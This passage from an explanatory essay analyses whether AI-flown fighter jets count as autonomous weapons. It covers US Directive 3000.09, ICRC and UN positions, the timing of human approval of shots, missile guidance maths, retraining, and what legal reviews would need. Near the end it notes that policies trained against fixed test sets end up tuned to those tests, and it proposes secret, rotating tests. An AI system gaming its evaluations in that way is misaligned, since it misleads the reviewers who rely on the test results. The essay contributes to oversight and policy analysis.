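Lawyers also disagree about what an operator must settle before letting an agent choose. According to Sari, the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that began when the user activated the weapon, so the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike it could make will be lawful. To make that realistic, the ICRC proposes limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use. Sari replies that nobody can verify a particular target before the weapon has found it. He argues that if machines may never make these legal judgments, no autonomous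 weapon could be lawful. The ICRC recommends prohibiting only weapons that are unpredictable or aimed at people and restricting the rest.

Sari's objection is strong against a weapon that searches a wide area for targets. It is much weaker in a one-on-one dogfight, where the operator can identify the opponent before the merge and the fight may last a minute or two. He accepts that a person who selects the target beforehand can finish verifying it before the weapon is used. Conditions such as a single known opponent make a fighter assigned to a named opponent easy to defend legally, but they also make ACE's fights a poor guide to war.

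It is also hard to say which machines belong to the weapon. Sari notes that the words "operating together" replaced a stricter requirement for "functionally integrated" components. When an Australian MQ-28 shot down a target drone in December 2025, a crewed Super Hornet tracked the target and shared the data. If software on the Super Hornet had identified the target and software on the MQ-28 had attacked it, only the two aircraft together would have done everything in the definition. On a literal reading, even an unarmed radar aircraft that supplied such data might need a legal review as part of a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended this.

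### Older automatic weapons

Weapons that select their own targets existed long before learned agents flew a fighter. Since around 1980, the US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun mounted on ships, to defend against missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode, it searches for approaching objects, identifies threats from their movement and fires, while the crew can stop it. That makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive.

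Operators can launch the Israeli Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of enemy air defences, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar switches off. People decided that hostile radars were lawful targets, compiled the library and set the confidence required for a match, but the Harpy selects which radar to attack. Its flying is simple compared with dogfighting, but it is far more clearly an autonomous weapon than the X-62A.

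A homing missile can out-turn any fighter and steers itself to the target, sometimes with its own radar. It is normally semi-autonomous because a pilot chose the target before launch. The US directive requires users of missiles that lock on after launch to follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. An AI-flown fighter assigned a specific opponent has the same problem of staying on the chosen target, but for longer, because it may chase that aircraft through several turns with others nearby.

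Death Claw, the F-16 system that flew automatic gun runs, is the closest older relative of a dogfighting agent because it aimed the gun by pointing the whole aircraft. It was a classical controller and a person had to supply the target, so it belongs with the named-opponent version even if its software also timed the burst. In that respect, replacing Death Claw with a learned agent changes which targets can be attacked, since Death Claw was of no practical use against other aircraft. Whether the learning itself makes a further difference is a separate question.

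### Is there time to ask a person?

Speed is the strongest reason to expect that dogfighting software will also be allowed to decide when to fire. Two fighters meeting head-on at 500 miles an hour each go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 in 1.7 seconds. If a remote operator's link takes half a second in each direction, and the operator needs one second to look at the picture and approve the shot, the approval arrives after two seconds, which is too late.

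Some chances to fire are much shorter. An aircraft crossing the 2020 simulator's gun cone at 500 feet per second, 1,000 feet from the shooter, would be inside it for 0.07 seconds, less than a person's reaction time. On this argument, automating the manoeuvring leads to automating the firing, because agents that had to wait for permission would miss shots that an enemy's agents took, and lose. Sari similarly argues that, in targeting generally, bringing a person back in after the software has selected a target is "operationally self-defeating".

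The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that software should time the shot, not that it should choose the opponent. Two fighters ten miles apart, closing at 1,200 miles an hour, reach the merge in 30 seconds. In that time, a person could check the other aircraft's identity and authorise the agent to attack it. The agent could then fire whenever it had a chance.

Pilots already commit to a shot before they can be sure of a hit, and the Navy teaches students to squeeze the trigger about a second early. If someone consented in advance to one attack by an AI agent, that interval would grow to perhaps a minute or two, and more could change in that time. The opposing pilot might eject, or a friendly aircraft might fly into the line of fire. The agent would need rules for holding its fire in such cases, and a person should be able to withdraw the consent.

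States disagree about how much a human can authorise in advance. When the UN experts finished their report, Turkey put on record its understanding that one passage does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. It added that control need not mean constant direct control of the weapon. Permission to attack one identified fighter easily fits this reading. Permission to attack anything hostile for the next three hours might also fit, though the software would then choose the targets.

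A pilot could also keep control of firing while software flew the aircraft. ACE's design allowed for a person to choose the targets and weapons, and in Saab's Gripen tests the software cued the pilot when to fire. A pilot aboard should be able to act on a cue when the nose stays on the target for a second or more, but would miss the briefest opportunities. No published test has compared an agent that fires for itself with one that cues a human, so it is unknown how much those missed shots would matter in real fights.

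The disadvantage of waiting for approval depends heavily on the weapon. It would be greatest with a gun, which needs the most exact pointing, and smaller with a heat-seeking missile. At long range, a few seconds for approval are easier to spare. The argument from speed is therefore weakest for the uncrewed aircraft the Air Force is buying, which it wants mainly for attacks from a distance.

A human supervisor can't stop a gun attack that takes 1.7 seconds, because vetoing a shot takes as much time as approving one. But a fighter turning at 18 degrees a second needs ten seconds to reverse its course, which could give the supervisor time to call off the next pass. A ship's crew supervises Phalanx in a similar way, by deciding when to switch it to automatic and when to switch it off. Supervision may be a sensible safeguard, but under the US definition a weapon that selects and attacks its targets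 is autonomous with or without a supervisor.

A fight among many aircraft is a better case for letting the agent choose, as new opponents may appear faster than a person can name them. Jamming is probably an even better one, because an uncrewed fighter that loses its link cannot get an operator's approval, however much time there is. For semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, the US directive requires that, if communications fail, the system may engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. A fighter limited to opponents named by a person could therefore finish its attack after losing contact, but it could not choose a new target. An air force that found this too restrictive would have to build an autonomous weapon and put it through the reviews for one.

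### What the Pentagon would require

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the Pentagon's summary. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It gives no number or fixed procedure for what is appropriate, so officials have to decide that for each weapon. The label given to an armed AI dogfighter would determine who had to approve it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions in the pending update, because people routinely treat terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" as interchangeable.

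The shot-approval and named-opponent versions would count as semi-autonomous and would not normally need the special senior review. They would still need to pass legal review and undergo realistic testing, and they would need trained operators and a clear interface. Air Force policy for its uncrewed wingmen is stricter than the directive in that it reserves the decision to release a weapon for a human operator. That seems to rule out the named-opponent version, at least if each release needs its own decision.

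A fighter that chose among opponents would need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023) reports the same requirement for autonomous weapons that have no exemption. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

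Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from review, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The 2023 version of the directive also exempts those that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. This exemption might cover an uncrewed fighter that shot back at an attacker. It could not reasonably cover one sent out to look for enemy aircraft, although the same agent might fly both missions. The Pentagon would have to decide whether the exemption applied to the mission or to the aircraft. If it applied to the aircraft, a fighter exempted for defence could also be sent to attack without review, which would be a large gap.

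The testing rules would probably be the hardest to satisfy. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. The directive also calls for retesting when the system changes. Last-minute software changes like those on the X-62A made sense for an experiment but would not be acceptable in a weapon that had already passed its tests.

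The published flights fall far short of this standard, which they were not designed to meet. The X-62A's opponents flew to an agreed plan, and its agents never had to tell an enemy from a friend. The directive sets no required failure rate, but if officials wanted to be 95 per cent sure that an agent would attack the wrong aircraft less than once in 1,000 engagements, they would need about 3,000 independent engagements without a mistake. At a dozen per flight, roughly the number on Frank Kendall's flight in 2024, that would take about 250 flights. Simulation could supply many more engagements, but they would count only if the simulated friends, airliners and decoys were as hard to identify as real ones.

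## Does learning make it a new form of weapon autonomy?

Governments classify a weapon by what it does once someone has activated it. Their main definitions ignore how its software came to behave as it does, so anyone who thinks a learned fighter is something new needs a different argument. A reasonable version has four steps:

1. Older guided weapons follow a control law, meaning a rule for steering, that people wrote.
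2. Designers give a learned agent a goal instead, and its tactics come out of training.
3. Those tactics determine when and how the agent uses force, and at what risk.
4. People who send such an agent to fight are therefore delegating something they have not delegated before.

### The rule a missile follows

Many homing missiles steer by proportional navigation. Sailors know the principle behind it: if another ship gets closer while its bearing stays the same, the two are going to collide. A homing missile turns until the bearing to its target stops changing. The basic formula is

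a = N × V × ω

- a is the sideways acceleration that the guidance system commands.
- N is a constant that the designers choose, usually between 3 and 5.
- V is the closing speed.
- ω is how fast the line from missile to target is turning.

If N is 4, the closing speed is 1,000 metres per second and the line is turning at 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) per second, the missile pulls 40 metres per second squared, or about 4 g.

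An engineer can work out much of the missile's behaviour from this one line. Against a target flying straight, a missile that responds instantly needs less acceleration as it closes in. With N at 4, the 40 metres per second squared would fall to 10 by halfway through the remaining flight. Against a target in a steady turn, the missile eventually needs N / (N − 2) times the target's acceleration, or twice as much with N at 4 and three times as much with N at 3. A missile that can pull only 15 g would therefore probably miss a target that kept turning at 9 g.

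A policy network fits on one line too. Each of Lockheed Martin's specialist policies had a single hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons. Leaving out the final scaling, such a network computes

commands = B f(A s + c) + d

Here s is the list of observations, f is a simple fixed function, and A, B, c and d hold the numbers that training adjusts. With 30 observations and four commands, the network would have about 430,000 of these numbers. Nobody chose them individually, and unlike N, none has a meaning of its own. Engineers can't tell from the numbers how the aircraft will respond to an opponent that turns harder, so they have to run the network to find out. Verification software can prove limits on a network's outputs, but in practice only for small networks or narrow ranges of inputs.

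This contrast sets the simplest old software against the most complicated new software, and there is a lot in between.

| Software | What people write | What the computer works out | What an engineer can check by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional navigation | The rule and its constant | Each command | Nearly everything |
| APL's scripted opponents, 2020 | The situations and a response to each | Which situation applies | Each rule, but not always how they combine |
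| ALPHA, 2016 | The tree of decisions and the scoring formula | Rules and thresholds, by evolutionary search | The tuned rules |
| Optimal control | A model of the aircraft and a goal | The manoeuvre | The model, the goal and whether the answer fits them |
| Learned policy | The simulator, rewards and training opponents | The tactics, stored as weights | The rewards and simulator, but not the tactics |

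Optimal control most blurs the line between following a written rule and pursuing a goal. The designers state a goal and a model, and a computer finds the steering that best serves the goal. Proportional navigation with a navigation constant of 3 solves one such problem. It hits a target flying straight with the least steering effort, measured as the sum of the squared accelerations. Engineers used it for years before anyone proved this. A missile can therefore follow a written rule and pursue a goal at the same time, and machines that pursue goals are not new.

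The claim that people wrote the older control laws is most accurate for software in service. Pope and colleagues observe that the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in use are still deterministic and rule-based, which they attribute to a general lack of trust in AI.

### Who wrote the tactics?

Scharre makes the best-known argument that training produced something its designers did not. He points out that nobody programmed Heron's agent to take head-on gunshots, and writes that it "learned this tactic all on its own". The first claim agrees with what Heron's staff said, but the second goes too far, because people wrote the reward and the simulator rules that made head-on shots advantageous.

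The head-on pass is also a weak example of an inhuman tactic. Pilots know it well, which is why their training rules ban it, though none could match the agent's accuracy in doing it. Scharre gives a better example from the board game Go. Against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that it had estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, based on a database of 30 million expert moves. Nobody has published comparable evidence of an original tactic in air combat. The nearest thing may be the outside turn that surprised the crew in the Have Remy flights, but that was one manoeuvre.

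The training method affects how much of an agent's tactics people write. If reward shaping fixes part of the solution in advance, as DeMay and colleagues argue, people are responsible for more of the behaviour of a heavily shaped agent like Lockheed's than of APL's self-play agent. Even in self-play, people choose the rules of the game, and those rules determine which tactics win.

Optimal control can also surprise its designers, but its surprises are usually easier to diagnose. Engineers can check an odd manoeuvre against the model and the goal, and they will usually find either a clever answer or a mistake in what they wrote. When a learned policy does something odd, it may have found a good tactic, or it may be in a situation that training covered badly. Engineers can't tell which from its weights, so they need more simulated fights, and possibly more flights.

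### Do the tactics determine how force is used?

*AI and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes flight and navigation, which AI may control on a military robot, from the "critical functions" that make a weapon autonomous, which are selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. On this view, a learned manoeuvre policy does not by itself make an aircraft an autonomous weapon.

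The policy can be described as navigation in a long-range missile attack, where it flies the aircraft to a launch point and a person can then approve the shot. That description doesn't suit a gun attack, because the policy that points the aircraft also determines the angle and moment of the attack. The ICRC uses "engage" to mean applying force to a target, and this kind of flying is part of that. But the policy still isn't selecting a target, so a fighter that attacks one named opponent does not become an autonomous weapon.

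Timing isn't new either, since fuzes have long determined when missiles explode. The handling of risk is a better candidate for something new. A homing missile destroys itself, so its designers don't have to weigh its survival against the kill. An agent flying a reusable aircraft has to make that tradeoff many times in a fight. Heron's staff gave damage dealt and damage avoided equal weight. But no person sets the agent's estimate of whether a particular pass offers better than even odds, which depends on what the network has learned.

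Run-time limits narrow what the tactics can determine, sometimes drastically. For example, a safety filter might keep the aircraft at least 500 feet from its opponent, the separation that US Air Force training rules required in 2020. Two fighters on a collision course at 500 miles an hour each close at about 1,470 feet per second. If the designers can't assume that the other pilot will turn away, their own aircraft has to move 500 feet sideways before the two pass. That takes about two seconds at 8 g, so it would have to start turning about 2,900 feet from the opponent. The simulated gun in the 2020 contest had a range of 3,000 feet, so this limit alone would have almost ruled out the head-on attack that won it.

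People who write such limits therefore keep some control over tactics, though only by ruling things out. The network still chooses among what remains.

### What the definitions make of learning

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examined twelve official definitions and found that only France's and China's mentioned learning. They consider the omission a serious gap because they attribute unpredictability, loss of control and doubts about responsibility to a machine's ability to adapt.

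The two definitions that mention learning are very narrow. France's 2016 definition covers weapons that have no link to the chain of command, would probably teach themselves, and could select targets outside their programmers' criteria. China's 2018 definition requires, among other things, that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The agents on the X-62A could be switched off at any moment, and there is no published evidence that they kept learning in flight.

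NATO's glossary offers the best official support for the view that learning creates a new form of autonomy. It defines an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules and produces a predictable outcome, and an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach goals, by a course that may be unpredictable. Read literally, these definitions make a missile using proportional navigation automated and a learned dogfighter autonomous. But the definition of autonomy covers systems in general, not only weapons, and Taddeo and Blanchard criticise it as too generic even for that.

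Their own definition also relies on goals. They propose that an autonomous weapon can change its internal states to achieve a goal, and can "identify, select or attack" a target, without another agent stepping in. Although they want the definition to include learning, they treat it as optional. The weapon *may* also be able to change its own operating rules, but they say explicitly that a rule-based system can qualify as well as a learning one.

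Taddeo and Blanchard define autonomy by goals and the ICRC defines it by function, so they classify landmines and some AI-flown fighters differently. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude a landmine because it only reacts to a trigger, but the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A fighter that attacks an opponent specified by a person falls outside the ICRC's definition, but it seems to fall within Taddeo and Blanchard's because of the word "or" in theirs, as does a homing missile. Their definition therefore widens the class of autonomous weapons without putting learned tactics in a separate class.

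Israel rejects all talk of machines making choices. In a 2018 statement that Taddeo and Blanchard include, it maintained that weapons decide nothing and that "humans are always those who decide". The statement also warned against science fiction. The ICRC wants binding new rules on autonomous weapons, but it agrees that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. If they are right, people who field a learned agent give it a task and still make the decision themselves. The argument that learning makes this a new form of autonomy can still hold, because it requires only that people leave the agent to work out tactics, whatever they call that.

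Fixed weights are a bigger problem for the argument. Taddeo and Blanchard borrow a test from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, who call an agent adaptable if its interactions can change the rules it runs on. By this test, a policy whose weights engineers freeze before take-off is adaptable in training but not in flight, when it is as fixed a function as proportional navigation. The agents described so far therefore can't rewrite themselves in mid-battle. Their behaviour is no easier to foresee, though, because a fixed function can still produce results its engineers didn't expect.

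### Two aircraft that behave identically

Suppose two uncrewed fighters would issue the same command in every possible situation, but engineers wrote the software of one as a long list of rules, while the other learned by self-play. Against the same opponent, both would make the same turns, shots and mistakes, so nothing about the fight could justify calling one more autonomous. The difference in their histories would not matter to the opposing pilot or to anyone on the ground, even if someone insisted that it made the learned one more autonomous, much as a perfect forgery differs from the original painting.

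In practice, nobody could know that the two were identical. If twelve numbers describe a fight between two aircraft and testers try ten values of each, they have a trillion situations to test, which would take about 12 days at a million a second. With twenty values of each number, testing would take 130 years, and it would still cover only single commands, not the sequences that make up a fight. Engineers have only a sample of the learned aircraft's behavior, but they can reason about the rule-based aircraft's behavior in many situations at once. If one rule blocks the trigger whenever the aircraft has lost track of its target, and no other rule overrides it, they know without testing that the aircraft won't fire in any such situation.

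So the two aircraft have the same autonomy, but people have different grounds for trusting them, and even that difference is one of degree. A rule-based program of a million lines can be as hard to predict as a network, and engineers can sometimes copy a learned policy into a short decision tree that people can read. Testers care about whether people can follow the software, and learning is only the most common reason they can't.

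Two real projects come close to the thought experiment. In the Have Raider test, the VISTA, later renamed the X-62A, rejoined a formation under a controller built with traditional control theory. The proposed Have Leash test would give the same job to a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers used the same method to look for hazards in both. But Have Raider's automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, which left the safety pilot as the main safeguard, whereas Have Leash would have an active filter. Learning explains only part of this difference, since flying such a filter on a full-size aircraft was one of Have Leash's main aims.

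### Retrained overnight

Suppose a fighter flown by a learned policy passes its legal review, and engineers retrain the policy that night on the day's flights. The next day the aircraft has the same gun, operator and orders, but the weights throughout its network have changed. Is it still the weapon that passed the review?

An engineer who changes a missile's navigation constant, N, from 4 to 3 can calculate that the missile now needs three times a turning target's acceleration instead of twice. Engineers can't calculate the effects of retraining an agent in this way. One version of Lockheed's agent lost 69 of its 300 test fights, and after another day of training it lost 57. Some of that difference may be chance, but nobody could have learned how the agent's behavior had changed by looking at the weights.

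Frequent updates are also part of the appeal. AFRL found that its engineers could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. Militaries may also have no choice but to update their agents often. Scharre cites OpenAI's agents for the computer game Dota 2, which won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 online games, but the researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps. Fighters receive new missiles and meet new opponents, so a policy that nobody may retrain would probably go out of date.

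The main legal check is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that more than 170 states are party to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States is not a party and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

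The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again if its functioning changes, for example through machine learning, in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. Retraining the policy that flies a fighter can affect how it engages targets with a gun, because the policy aims the gun. If the fighter carries only long-range missiles, engineers could argue that retraining the policy affects neither selection nor engagement. Taken strictly, the ICRC's position would require a new review after every night of retraining that changed how the aircraft attacks.

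American rules are more permissive. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a legal review of an intended modification and, after changes to a fielded system, further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive doesn't define how much a network has to change to differ substantially. Officials would have to compare behaviour rather than weights, because two quite different sets of weights can produce nearly the same flying, and a small change in weights can matter a great deal in one situation.

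Part of the directive's testing requirements also fits hand-written software better than learned software. After a change, testers must identify any new "operating states", and may have to retest the whole system if the transitions between states have changed. An APL scripted opponent has such states because its programmers wrote them. Lockheed's agent has a rough equivalent in its three specialists. A single network like Heron's has a continuous range of responses, so testers have no list of states to compare.

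Testers must also confirm that AI software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that its developers can correct bad behaviour quickly. The directive therefore requires both fast changes and careful checks after each one. Simulation can partly reconcile these requirements. If officials wanted each version to complete 3,000 five-minute engagements without a mistake, the engagements would total 250 hours. A simulator running a hundred times faster than real time would finish them in two and a half hours. Flying them would take months, so most versions produced overnight would be used in combat on the basis of simulated tests.

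Lawyers may not be able to review a weapon as quickly as it can be retrained in a simulator. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* is about soldiers who modify weapons in the field. A change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and the article argues, citing Ukraine, that a single central office cannot keep up with new requests. Buchan thinks commanders and their legal advisers can carry out reviews themselves, but doubts they would have the technical knowledge, or access to experts, when the weapon depends on AI.

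A weapon that kept learning during battle would escape this review process, because it could change within hours of being reviewed. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have ruled out some of this learning by requiring that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters presumably include targets, area and duration, so a fighter that learned in flight to turn more sharply while hunting the same target in the same area might still comply.

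### Foreseeing what it will do

The ICRC's main worry about machine learning is that it makes a weapon's effects hard to predict. It argues that using a weapon whose output people can't understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing", and it lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects. This reasoning is most convincing for systems that change after an attack has begun and for learned software that picks targets, but it would be too broad if applied to every weapon that contains a trained network. If the software no longer learns and can attack only one identified aircraft, within a fixed area and for two minutes, it may be hard to predict how it will manoeuvre but easy to predict whom it will attack.

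Whether that is good enough depends on what people have to be able to predict. An earlier UN draft required the *effects* of lethal autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) protested in January that the drafters had deleted this. The four requirements were back by July, but the July draft applied them to the weapons' *operation and functioning*, according to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A learned manoeuvre policy could plausibly meet a standard about effects. It would have much more trouble meeting one that required an explanation of why it broke left. The requirements would apply to the policy only if the fighter also selected its targets, because a fighter limited to a named opponent falls outside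 the UN description.

The Pentagon has addressed the problem through testing and design rules, without changing its definition. Its directive now requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. In a CNAS (2023) commentary, Scharre called this language new and linked it to the spread of deep learning since 2012. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so a fighter with a learned policy would have to meet it even if a human chose its targets.

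That is consistent with his views on the 2020 contest. He thinks learned agents fight in an inhuman way and that militaries should exploit it, but he doesn't argue that this makes them a separate class of weapon. He also expects commanders to accept an agent more readily when they can see where its advantage lies, such as in quick reflexes, than when they can't understand its long-term plan. By that test a dogfighting agent should be fairly easy to accept, since Banger could see what was beating him even though he couldn't stop it.

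A commander can't predict every turn a human pilot will make either, and nobody can read a pilot's tactics from their brain. In this respect a learned agent is more like a pilot than a missile. People have long delegated tactics to other people and steering to machines. Delegating tactics to software that nobody can read is new, at least at this level of skill. The last step of the argument holds in that limited form, because the division of labour is new but the category of weapon is not.

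However, a squadron can ask its pilots what they were trying to do and discipline them, which it cannot do with a learned policy. Its pilots also have different weaknesses, whereas every aircraft running the same version of a policy has the same ones. If an enemy found a manoeuvre that beat one of 500 such aircraft, the same manoeuvre could beat them all until engineers retrained the policy.

### Answering for it

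The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004. He argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers can't foresee what the machines will do, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The law article *Machine Learning Weapons* (2019) cites him, and Taddeo and Blanchard count such gaps among the consequences of adaptable weapons.

For a manoeuvre policy, the responsibility gap looks small. If an agent fired through its own wingman, investigators could ask whether the designers had penalised that in training, whether testers had tried it, and whether the operator had sent the aircraft in with friendly aircraft too close. Any of them might be at fault. If all of them had taken proper care, it would be an accident that was nobody's fault, which also happens with ordinary missiles. Investigators could also replay the recorded inputs to see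 what the network had commanded, but they would need the same type of processor, because rounding differences between processors changed the outcomes of Lockheed's fights.

They probably couldn't find the reason for the shot, though. With a written control law, they might trace the shot to a mistake in one line, but with a network they would have to infer the cause from its behaviour in similar situations, and they could easily infer the wrong one.

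### What a legal review would have to examine

Buchan writes that reviewers don't have to be engineers, but must understand a weapon's training processes, test results and likely effects well enough to judge it. For a learned manoeuvre policy, that points to evidence that a review of a conventional missile would not need:

- **The rewards and the simulator.** Reviewers should ask which risks earned a penalty in training and which the simulator left out. The 2020 rules had no cost for debris and no bystanders.
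- **What the agent does after it has won.** The simulated fights of 2020 ended when one aircraft's health reached zero, so an agent trained only on them would never have met a crippled opponent, still less a pilot on a parachute. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has bailed out of an aircraft in distress. The designers would have to add such cases to training, or write a separate rule that stops the gun.
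- **Where missed shots and wreckage fall.** A tactic that drags fights down to low altitude, or fires downwards, changes the danger to people below, even if the target is lawful.
- **The limits outside the network.** Reviewers can read and check a written filter more easily than a policy. They need to know which rules it enforces, and which ones depend on the agent having learned them.
- **The exact version.** A result applies to one set of weights, on one type of processor, in one type of aircraft.
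- **The rules for changing it.** The review could approve a procedure as well as a version, for example by allowing retraining without a new opinion as long as the rewards, targets and limits stay the same and the new policy passes a fixed set of tests.

The last item is the most practical answer to overnight retraining, but engineers who train against a fixed set of tests will in time produce policies tuned to those tests, as Lockheed may have done when it chose its entry by scores on the same 300 fights. Reviewers would have to keep some tests secret from the developers and replace them regularly. To show what had changed, they could also run the old and new policies through the same recorded fights and have a person review every case in which the two fired at different moments.
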